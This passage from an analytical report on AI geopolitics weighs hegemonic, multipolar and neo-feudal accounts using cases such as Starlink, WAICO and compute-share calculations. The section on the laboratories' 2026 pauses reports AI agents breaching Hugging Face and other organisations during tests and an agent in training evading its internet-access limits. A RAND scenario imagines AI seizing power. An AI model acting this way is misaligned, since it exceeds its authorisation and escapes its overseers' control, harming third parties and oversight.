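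The United Arab Emirates kept more freedom over models than over chips, because Washington can refuse an export licence for a chip but nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, was adapted from one of Alibaba's open models and ran on American chips. The choice of chips fits the hegemonic account, while the choice of model fits the multipolar one.

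Kazakhstan, which borders both China and Russia and describes itself as a middle power, hedged more successfully. In 2024 researchers at a Kazakh university released a Kazakh-language model adapted from one by the American company Meta. In 2025 the government opened a supercomputer built on Nvidia chips and announced a $2 billion deal to buy more. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan became a founding member of a new AI organisation led by China in July 2026, and that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership in Shanghai. But joining an organisation is much easier than replacing a supplier of chips. Kazakhstan's hedging would be tested more strongly if Washington made it choose, as it had made G42 choose.

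In both countries, rivalry may have sped up adoption without the fear that the claim describes. Milner and Solstad suggest that states gain more from selling technology when competition between them is intense, especially if the buyers are their rivals' enemies. When the United States and China compete for customers, a middle power can get chips, models and training sooner and on better terms. The rivalry would then be between the sellers, and it gives the buyer no particular reason to loosen its safety rules.

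### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Kazakhstan joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China first proposed the organisation in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Indonesia and Pakistan also signed.

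Under the multipolar account, a rising power that dislikes the leading power's institutions will build its own. At the opening of the conference in Shanghai, Xi presented China as a partner for developing countries and offered them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. InfoCom reports that he also called for AI to remain under human control and objected to defining national security too broadly. Since American export controls rest on national security, the objection served China's interests as well as other buyers'.

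The members look more like a group of governments that want another option than a military bloc. Brazil and Indonesia are not Chinese allies, and Kazakhstan buys American chips. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, attended the signing and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That worry describes many members better than loyalty to Beijing does.

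WAICO's stated aims place no limit on what a company may build. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists them as promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. If the organisation later writes rules and lets inspectors check compliance, it could supply the reciprocity that the multipolar account requires, at least among its members, though the United States would still be outside it. For now, WAICO is better evidence that states are competing for followers than that they are cooperating on safety.

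### Do states really copy one another?

Critics object that states under similar outside pressure respond differently because their domestic institutions differ. Sweden's parliament knew for years that railways could move troops and still refused to pay for them. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that armies differ in whether they can afford an innovation and reorganise themselves to use it. A defence ministry that buys the same AI system as its rival may still get little from it if its data are poor or its officers ignore the results.

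AI may also reverse the politics in Milner and Solstad's model, where rivalry matters because it helps a government overcome industries that oppose new technology. In AI, some of the richest companies want faster adoption and already lobby for it. Foreign competition gives them an argument for a policy they would have sought anyway, and a government that adopts the policy may be responding more to their lobbying than to the rival.

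Waltz replied that he had explained the pressures on states, not each government's decisions. He wrote that structures "shape and shove", which leaves governments free to resist and bear the consequences. Sweden offers some support for this view. Many of the same landowners opposed railways before and after 1853, but the war changed the outcome. Neoclassical realists later took a middle position, in which outside pressure sets the direction and domestic politics determines how quickly and how well a state responds.

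The reply saves the theory but weakens the claim about AI. If governments can resist, rivalry doesn't force them to do anything, although resisting may leave them worse off. The harm is also smaller than it was in Prussia's day, because conquest has rarely wiped out a state since 1945. A country with a hostile neighbour may suffer badly if it neglects military AI, while one without may lag for decades and lose mainly income. Realists would also have to say how soon the laggards should suffer, because otherwise they could explain away any country that keeps strict rules and prospers by saying the harm hasn't come yet.

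## If companies hold state-like power: what the neo-feudal account predicts for AI

The hegemonic and multipolar accounts explain AI policy by what states want and fear, while in the neo-feudal account the companies that own essential infrastructure also help decide that policy.

Scholars of international relations who compare the present with the Middle Ages usually mean that authority overlaps, so that no ruler has the last word. Some economists who make the comparison mean that people and businesses depend on the owners of digital infrastructure much as peasants depended on lords. Either condition could exist without the other. The European Union divides authority among many public bodies, none of which resembles a feudal lord. A strong state with clear authority could let one company charge everyone for an essential service.

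### Overlapping authority

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the Australian international relations scholar Hedley Bull considered whether sovereign states might give way to a modern, secular version of medieval Christendom. He called this a "new mediaevalism" and described its main feature as "a system of overlapping authority and multiple loyalty".

According to Baaz, in *International Law in a “New Medievalism”*, Bull asked whether bodies such as companies and churches were undermining governments' ability to control their economies, politics and law, not just whether powerful ones existed. He looked at five trends: states joining regional blocs, states breaking up, private groups using violence across borders, organisations working across borders, and technology unifying the world. In the 1970s he found too little evidence of a new medieval order, which he suspected would be more violent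 than the system of states.

In 2001 the political scientist Jörg Friedrichs reviewed the same five trends and found the evidence much stronger. About fifteen years later, Baaz thought the trends were still accelerating, citing the European Union, the internet, private military companies and the collapse of states such as Libya and Syria. But he claimed only that the comparison is useful for understanding globalisation.

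Applied to AI, Bull's question is whether governments can still make rules for AI companies and enforce them. Overlapping authorities can restrain a company more than a single authority would, unless the company can play them off against each other. For example, a company that sells an AI service in France answers to French and European authorities, and the chips it uses may be subject to American export law.

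*Back to the Future* (Kobrin, 1999) applies the medieval comparison to the digital economy. Medieval authority followed personal ties more than fixed borders. William Marshal, a vassal of the kings of both England and France, refused to cross the Channel with King John to attack the French king, to whom he had also sworn loyalty. Kobrin thought that electronic markets would again loosen the tie between authority and territory. In his example, a customer in Germany buys music from a French company whose website is hosted in India, and pays from an electronic account in the Cayman Islands. It is unclear which of the four governments may tax the sale.

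An AI service can be just as scattered, with a model trained in one country, run in a second and used in a third. But even when a government cannot tell where a sale took place, it can still find the data centre. Modern governments also do not readily accept divided loyalties. Marshal was able to keep his allegiance to two kings, whereas the Emirati company G42 had to choose between its Chinese and American partners. Kobrin himself did not expect states to disappear or manors to return.

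RAND's *U.S.-China Rivalry in a Neomedieval World*, a 2023 study from an American research institute, uses "neomedieval" more broadly, for a period of weakening states that began around 2000. In The National Interest's *Not-So-Great Powers*, its lead author, Timothy Heath, summarises the study's argument that the American and Chinese governments have both lost legitimacy and capacity, and that neither could mobilise its people as governments did in the world wars. He therefore thinks total war between them is very unlikely, and expects smaller clashes and proxy conflicts, often interrupted by crises at home. He also thinks these trends will matter more than any particular technology, and points out that the most advanced military equipment in history did not save the American position in Afghanistan.

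If Heath is right, a state that falls behind in AI risks less than its leaders fear, because its rival is too weak to exploit the advantage fully. That weakens the justification for loosening rules. But a decline in state power does not show that companies have gained it. Some of that power may have gone to militias or criminal networks, and some may have disappeared.

### Dependence on the owners of infrastructure

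Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in his book *Technofeudalism* that digital platforms have replaced markets and that rent has replaced profit. Rent here means income from controlling something others need, while profit comes from making and selling things in competition. He called Amazon a digital fiefdom in a 2024 WIRED interview, *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism*.

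Suppose a workshop makes a lamp for $60 and sells it on a platform for $100. The platform charges $30 for access, leaving the workshop $10. In an ordinary market the workshop would move to a cheaper shop, but it can't if its customers search only on the platform. Varoufakis calls businesses in this position vassals. He argues in *Jacobin magazine's David Moscrop reviews my Technofeudalism* (Moscrop, 2024) that they still produce the value, but the platforms' owners take part of their profits and remove that money from circulation, which makes the economy less stable.

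AI models fit this description only in part. A firm that builds its product on another company's model can lose access at any time, as Chinese-owned firms did when Anthropic barred them in 2025. But the firm can usually switch to another developer's model or run an open one itself. Chips and data centres are harder to replace, so their owners are closer to Varoufakis's lords.

Evgeny Morozov objects to the neo-feudal account in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*. The economist Cédric Durand, who defends a version of the account, summarises the objection in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*. Morozov argues that capitalism has always relied partly on coercion, for example when rich countries extracted wealth from poor ones, so monopolies and political favours do not make an economy feudal. He also argues that the big technology companies produce things, since Alphabet and Amazon would otherwise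 have no reason to spend tens of billions on research.

The dispute is partly about a word, but it also affects what to expect of AI companies. A lord with captive peasants has little reason to hurry, while a capitalist who may lose customers must keep improving. The companies' huge spending on data centres looks like the capitalism Morozov describes. Yet a company might also spend heavily now to control a platform that everybody will later need, and then collect rent from it. Both views are compatible with a race today, but they differ over whether it will end once a company has won.

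### The technopolar world

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded Eurasia Group, is more concerned with companies' power over governments. In 2021 he argued that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning that a few technology companies were shaping world politics alongside states. Bremmer, in *Who runs the world?*, describes three possible futures:

- **A technology cold war.** The American and Chinese governments assert control, companies line up behind their home governments, and other countries have to choose a side.
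- **A globalised digital order.** Companies refuse to take sides and go on selling everywhere. They compete with one another for profit and with governments for influence.
- **A technopolar order.** Governments lose so much power to companies that the companies become the main actors in world politics.

Rivalry between states would set the pace of AI only in the cold war future. In the other two, a government that loosened its rules to keep up with a foreign state would be responding to a secondary pressure.

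By 2025 Bremmer thought that none of the three had fully come about. He wrote in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that states had hit back. China answered American export controls with restrictions of its own and brought its technology sector under control. Companies that depended on open markets, such as Apple and Tesla, suffered, while those with close ties to Washington, such as Microsoft and the data company Palantir, did well. Bremmer now sees two systems. In China, companies serve the Communist Party's goals. In the United States, corporate and state power are fusing, as technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state try to capture it. His main example is Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Musk spent nearly $300 million on Trump's 2024 campaign and received sweeping authority over the federal government.

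A "fusion" of technology companies and the state could leave either side in charge. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) introduces a debate between people who think technology owners use the state to enrich themselves and people who think the Republican Party has tamed these owners, who are now paying tribute to Trump. Musk's career supports the second view at least as well as the first. He left his government post in May 2025, and when he quarrelled with Trump the following month, the president threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts. Access that depends on a president's favour and can be withdrawn within weeks is less secure than a medieval noble's hereditary title.

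### Starlink in Ukraine

Bremmer's best-known case is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In early 2022, as Russian tanks approached Kyiv and a communications blackout loomed, SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine and switched on coverage within days. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so it could attack Russian naval targets with submarine drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation. According to Bremmer, even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

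Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea, then corrected himself and said that it had never been on there. Withdrawing a service during an operation is more serious than declining to extend it, which any supplier might do. But in both versions, one businessman denied a government at war the means for an attack it had decided on.

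Musk had this power because Ukraine's forces needed the connection, had no substitute at short notice, and used a service that its owner could limit by area. An army that relies on an AI model running on a company's computers may be in the same position. If the army runs a copy of the model on its own machines, the company cannot switch it off, but the army may still need the company's updates. A government that worries about this dependence will try to own or duplicate the system, which gives it a reason to adopt AI regardless of rival states' progress.

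Bremmer goes further in *Who runs the world?*, arguing that without Western technology companies Russia would have knocked Ukraine offline within weeks and effectively won the war. Nobody can test that claim. Ukrainian soldiers and Western weapons also helped stop the invasion, and the companies were helping a country that their own government supported. The Crimean refusal is stronger evidence of independent power, because Musk went against Ukraine's wishes.

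The American government responded by paying SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine, under a contract the Pentagon confirmed in June 2023. The contract gave Washington more say over a service that had depended largely on Musk's goodwill.

### Rival companies and bargaining governments

Three predictions for AI follow from Bremmer's thesis. The first is that companies set the pace, so launches and delays should depend more on decisions inside companies than on laws or ministerial speeches.

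The second is that companies respond more to one another than to foreign states. Suppose American companies as a group are six months ahead of China, but the best of them is only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. By Amodei's reasoning, the country has six months to spare for a slowdown, but the leading company has only one, because it would lose first place at home if it paused for longer. A slowdown would then need an agreement among American companies, or a law that binds them all, well before it needed an agreement with Beijing.

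The third prediction is that governments bargain with companies for restraint, because they need the companies' technology and know less about it than the companies do. They offer contracts, chips or light regulation in exchange for promises. The voluntary accord of September 2026 looks like such a bargain. But a government may also choose promises because it doesn't want binding rules, so a bargain doesn't show that the government lacked the power to impose them.

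### The laboratories' pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the leading American laboratories slowed some of their own work. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

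Anthropic disclosed similar trouble at the end of July, when it said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published a month later, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. AP linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not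 reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions support the first prediction. The companies announced the pauses as their own and made them after accidents in their own systems, while China was as strong a rival as before. The pauses also count against any simple version of the second prediction, because a company that fears its competitors above all should not pause unless they do. Perhaps the companies feared the consequences of an accident more. An agent that escapes its test environment can damage the company that built it, and by September a US senator was investigating the Hugging Face breach. The government may therefore have influenced the pauses without ordering them.

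Competitors did not stop when OpenAI did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident of 20 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of ending its August hold. The pauses were short and mostly covered work that had become dangerous to continue, so they give little evidence of whether a company would slow down for months to prevent an accident.

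Amodei tried to make restraint more general in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

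A company can admit evaluators without losing much time, whatever its competitors do. But a company that slows down loses ground unless the others slow down too, and nobody made a binding promise to do that in September. One would expect this if each company feared the rest. Anthropic's own rules already reflected this concern. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The competitor could be Chinese, but Anthropic's closest competitors were American.

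The evidence on bargaining is weaker. In September, Trump rejected guardrails and promised not to slow AI down, so his government was hardly pressing companies for restraint. Their pauses went further than anything he had asked for. A proper test would need a government that wanted to slow its companies down but could get only what they would concede.

### What states can still do to companies

Companies operate inside states, which can license, tax and punish them. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, yet it could sell its H20 and H200 chips to China only when the US government agreed, and the H200 only in return for a share of the proceeds. The state charged a company for access to a market, which is the reverse of the relationship Varoufakis describes. China has been harsher, and in November 2020 its regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company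 founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin.

Governments can also take over companies. The United States took control of its railways in December 1917 to move troops and supplies, and ran them until 1920. American law still lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders. No AI company has an army, and Bremmer himself says the military order belongs to states and only the United States can send forces everywhere in the world.

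In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse the government's terms, which a simple instrument of the state could not have done, but the supply chain risk label then threatened its business with other customers. Musk's refusal over Crimea had milder consequences for him, but he was refusing Ukraine, which had no power to tax or license SpaceX in the United States.

Governments cannot always use their power over companies, however. When President Harry Truman seized American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A government that seized an AI laboratory would get the laboratory's computers and models, but the researchers could resign. A government that believes it is in a race with China also has a strong reason not to disrupt its best companies, so rivalry between states makes companies more powerful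 at home.

The most extreme neo-feudal forecast is that AI will remove states' remaining advantages. *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026), a preprint that has not passed peer review, argues that AI could make most human labour unnecessary within a decade and leave a tiny class of infrastructure owners in control. These owners would have autonomous weapons, surveillance and personalised propaganda, whereas earlier rulers needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders. The author calls the result a "neo-feudal equilibrium" and expects the state to become subordinate to the owners, merge with them or give way to them.

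The preprint uses evidence about the present to support its main claims about a future with far more capable AI. It counts twenty consecutive years of decline in global freedom as strong support for the view that the post-war order is breaking up for good. But many of the countries that became less free now have stronger governments with fewer checks on them, which is close to the opposite of feudalism. The preprint presents its division of society into groups of 1, 5 and 94 per cent as a stylised model, not a precise prediction. Its argument that the new order would be stable also assumes that the owners could arm themselves before any government stopped them. Those owners still depend on governments for export licences and for permission to build power plants and data centres. A government that saw a private army forming would also have every reason to use its own army while it still could.

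## How to measure who holds power over AI

Each of the three accounts fits some facts about AI, so choosing between them requires measuring who holds how much power. The analyst has to decide whether to compare states or companies, what to count (chips, data centres, frontier models, money or users), and whether to report the leader's share, its lead over the runner-up, or one number for the whole distribution. These choices can change the verdict. For example, the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, which looks like hegemony, but no company owns much more than a quarter of it.

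### The effective number of players

One way to sum up a distribution is the effective number of players:

N = 1 ÷ Σs²

Here s is each player's share of the total, written as a fraction. Four equal players each have a share of 0.25, so the squares add up to 0.25 and N is 4. If one player has everything, N is 1. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, and Milner and Solstad's index of concentration starts from the same sum of squares.

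In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and progress. If everyone else together had the remaining 10 per cent, the squares of the three shares are 0.5625, 0.0225 and 0.01. They add up to 0.595, so N, which is 1 divided by that sum, is about 1.7. Splitting the last 10 per cent among ten countries barely changes the result.

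A value near 1 fits the hegemonic account, a value near 2 fits a bipolar order, and 3 or more fits the multipolar account. In this example the value is 1.7, which is close to 2 even though the leader has five times as much as the runner-up. Two players with 71 and 29 per cent would also give 1.7, so it is safer to report the ratio between the top two as well. The formula also can't detect a neo-feudal order if the analyst counts only states, because that leaves companies out of the sum.

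### Compute by country and by company

The newest country figures come from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That gives an N of 1.8 if one player holds the other 18 per cent, and 1.9 if many countries share it. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so compute by country favours the hegemonic account.

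Counting owners gives a different result. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 25 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American "hyperscalers" that run the largest data centres, together owned 71 per cent. If the other four had equal shares of the remaining 46 per cent and every other owner's share were negligible, N would be 8.7. The four shares are unequal, which lowers N, but it stays at about 6 or above as long as none of the four owns more than Google.

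The five largest of the six to nine players are American companies under one government, not separate states, so this count does not support the multipolar account. It supports the neo-feudal account only to the extent that the companies can act against Washington's wishes.

Owning AI hardware also differs from using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A ranking of owners therefore leaves out two of the most important frontier AI companies, and it counts machines toward cloud providers that have promised them to others.

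China's share depends on what the count includes. The ownership figure of 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign computers that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI estimates that through 2025 smugglers brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total and would raise its share from just over 5 to about 8 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures gigawatts of power and gets 11 per cent, presumably because the chips in China do less work for the same electricity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because reliable information is scarce. Even a large error would not change the verdict, since N would be about 1.8 if China had 20 per cent and the United States still had 72.

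Some published counts are not credible. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to do the work of more than 120 H100s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts the whole world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

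### Chips and data centres

Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, so N for chip designers is below 2.8. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, with N close to 1, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC clearly owns a chokepoint, and neither the United States nor China dominates this layer.

Shares do not show how badly a shortage would hurt each side. Epoch AI modelled a crisis over Taiwan by tracing chips through the Chinese and US economies, and found China 2.7 times as exposed to disruption as the United States. China's own production offers limited protection, since Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

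The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. But this count doesn't reflect how much data centres differ in size. Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

### The gap between models

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Yet Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. By March 2026 the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent. The two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to the Stanford report as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

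The two organisations score models differently, and the percentage gap between two scores does not show how long the follower needs to catch up. A small gap can represent a long time. For example, on Epoch's index, where leading models score around 150, a gap of 8 points is only about 5 per cent, but it is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.5.

scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even a gap in months depends on the method, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in October, and American models scored 148 in January and 152 in May. The gap is nine months measured from the weaker American model and five measured from the stronger one. A smooth line through the American scores, which is the method scaling01 prefers, passes 150 in March and gives a gap of seven months.

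If seven months is right, the United States leads alone and has some time before it is caught. If the models are nearly equal, the order is bipolar. Counting models also suggests a bipolar order. The 2026 Stanford index has 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), so N for those two countries is 1.9. But a single model that is better than all the others may matter more to a military planner than 30 good, cheap ones.

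Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. This favours the multipolar account, because a government with enough chips can use nearly the best AI without depending on a company or state that might cut it off.

### Money and users

AI companies spend far more than governments do on AI research. Stanford's latest figure for private AI investment in the United States, reported by Caixin Global, is $285.9 billion, about 87 times the $3.3 billion of federal non-defence research money that Segal cites. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?* gives the combined capital spending of the five biggest cloud companies as $256 billion in 2024, $443 billion in 2025 and a planned $645 billion in 2026. Epoch AI puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

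These figures are not directly comparable, because capital spending buys buildings and equipment, some of it for purposes other than AI, and the public figure excludes defence. Still, corrections would have to be enormous to reverse the result. Ownership of the largest machines has moved in the same direction. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share of the world's AI supercomputers held by governments and universities had fallen. (It also found the 75 and 15 per cent shares for the United States and China.) This evidence favours the neo-feudal account only as far as money buys authority, and a government can regulate a company without outspending it.

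The Chinese models' share of the world market is hard to find, and the available revenue figure does not support West's view that China leads in spreading its models. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. If those eight companies were the whole market, the Chinese share would be about 9 per cent. Revenue understates China's reach, because a company in Jakarta that downloads a free Chinese model and runs it on its own computers pays the developer nothing. It may also overstate the influence of American firms, since many of their customers can switch providers.

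### The results together

| What the analyst counts | Latest figure | N | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by country | US 72%, China about 10% | 1.8 to 1.9 | Hegemonic |
| Compute by owner | Google about 25%, five US companies 71% | 6 to 9 | Neo-feudal, if companies can defy Washington |
| Chip design | Nvidia over 60% | Below 2.8 | Neo-feudal, though Washington licenses exports |
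| Chip manufacture | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | About 1 | Neo-feudal |
| Data centres by country | US 5,427, over ten times any other | Not calculated | Hegemonic |
| Lead of US models over Chinese ones, in time | Seven months on average | Not applicable | Hegemonic |
| Lead of US models over Chinese ones, in score | 2.7% | Not applicable | Neither: bipolar |
| Lag of open models | Four months on average | Not applicable | Multipolar |
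| Company spending against public research | $443 billion (five firms, 2025) against $3.3 billion (US, non-defence) | Not applicable | Neo-feudal |
| Chinese AI revenue | Six firms earn 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic | About 1.2 (two national groups) | Hegemonic |

The rows overlap and differ in importance, so they should not simply be counted. American companies own most of the compute partly because they spend the most, so the compute and spending rows partly measure the same thing. Someone who thinks compute determines everything else should give the compute row the most weight and conclude that the order is hegemonic. Someone who thinks most users need only a good, cheap model should give more weight to the open models, which make the American lead less useful.

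### Where the count goes wrong

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of power. Stanford HAI warns that AI is outpacing the tests and that doubts about their reliability are growing. Even an accurate score measures only what a model can do, and a country's power also depends on how it uses the model. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate the world by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. The country would have to use AGI for valuable work at a lower cost than the alternatives. AGI could increase its power through economic growth, influence over information and new military capabilities. It could also weaken the country by escaping its makers' control or causing political trouble at home.

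In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman compares AI models to cars. Racing drivers care whether a car can reach 500 miles an hour, but almost everyone else is content with 100. Likewise, the best model may matter for cybersecurity and some research but be irrelevant to most users. If so, a seven-month lead gives the United States an advantage in a few fields, not command of the whole AI economy.

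A second mistake is to assume that the country where a company is based controls its computers. American hyperscalers often build abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, and outside investors sometimes own part of a data centre. Epoch's category for China covers companies based there, whose chips the Chinese government does not necessarily own. Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese firm. The Malaysian government can cut off its electricity, Washington can restrict the chips, and the Chinese firm decides what runs on it. Counting by owner assigns the whole data centre to the United States, while counting by location assigns it to Malaysia. Neither method records the Chinese user.

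A third mistake is to infer a trend from a measurement at a single moment. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales had always grown at that rate, the past year's chips would make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. A country that had bought none before could reach 18 per cent of the total by buying 30 per cent of that year's supply.

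Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers raised their share from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, while the share that Chinese companies own fell. But Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031, with Europe at 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States at 11. That would leave the United States with about 69 per cent and make N about 2. The assumed share for China may be too high, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

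### Does AI itself change the order?

So far this report has used AI as evidence about the world order, but AI could also change that order. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight scenarios for AGI, which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They reviewed existing work and interviewed 26 experts, mostly in AI. They chose the scenarios for their possible impact rather than their likelihood, and they do not claim that any will happen.

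The scenarios differ in whether one actor leads or several race closely, and in who gains. In "The New '90s", American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government, and everyone else is more than a year behind. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China gains the lead by using AGI throughout its economy and selling surveillance technology abroad, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. Both end in a hegemonic order, led by the United States in the first and by China in the second. "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" begins with companies in several countries building AGI, but the United States and its allies share rules and deny their rivals chips, and the American lead grows.

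"Cold War 2" describes a bipolar world in which the United States and China build roughly equal AGI, and their mistrust leaves little room to cooperate on safety. "The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident that frightens governments into a treaty with inspections, though both powers secretly keep funding advanced AI. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it will fall behind forever and takes drastic action, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. Gilpin expected declining leading states to consider preventive war, but in this scenario the challenger considers it.

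"The Wild Frontier" assumes that AGI is cheap. States, companies, criminals and political radicals all get it, and governments exhaust themselves dealing with the consequences. In the interviews, Pavel and colleagues described a similar outcome as a "neomedieval world" of weak states and fragmented societies. This outcome resembles Bull's overlapping authority more than Varoufakis's fiefdoms, because nobody can charge for access to a technology that everybody can build. "The AGI Coup" fits none of the three accounts, since badly controlled AI systems take power from both companies and governments.

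These scenarios depend heavily on the cost of building AGI. If it still needs vast amounts of compute, only a few states and companies will be able to afford it. If a technical breakthrough made it cheap, it would spread widely. The current evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. But Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, matches it on several benchmarks, largely because OLMo's developers chose their training data more carefully. Chatham House says a fall in AI companies' valuations could shift effort from frontier models to cheaper open ones, which would help smaller countries.

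Governments can also concentrate AI development through export controls or by funding a few developers, and can spread it by letting companies publish their models. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the world order affects how many actors build AGI, and that the number of actors in turn affects the order. On this reasoning, AI has no fixed tendency towards one kind of order, and the claim that it will inevitably produce a single winner is too strong.

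None of RAND's eight scenarios ends with a company in charge. They are divided by whether one actor or many will lead, but this division does not separate a leading company from its government. "The New '90s" avoids the problem by assuming that the company and government work in close partnership. The neo-feudal account would add a ninth scenario in which a few companies build AGI, keep it, and bargain with every government that wants to use it. Several of RAND's interviewees worried about AGI in private hands and preferred a partnership that combined companies' ability to innovate with government oversight.

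## How to model whether competition makes players trade safety for speed

Counts of chips and models show who is ahead in AI, but not whether being ahead or behind makes a government careless. Analysts usually study that question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They list the players, their options and how much each player values each outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own.

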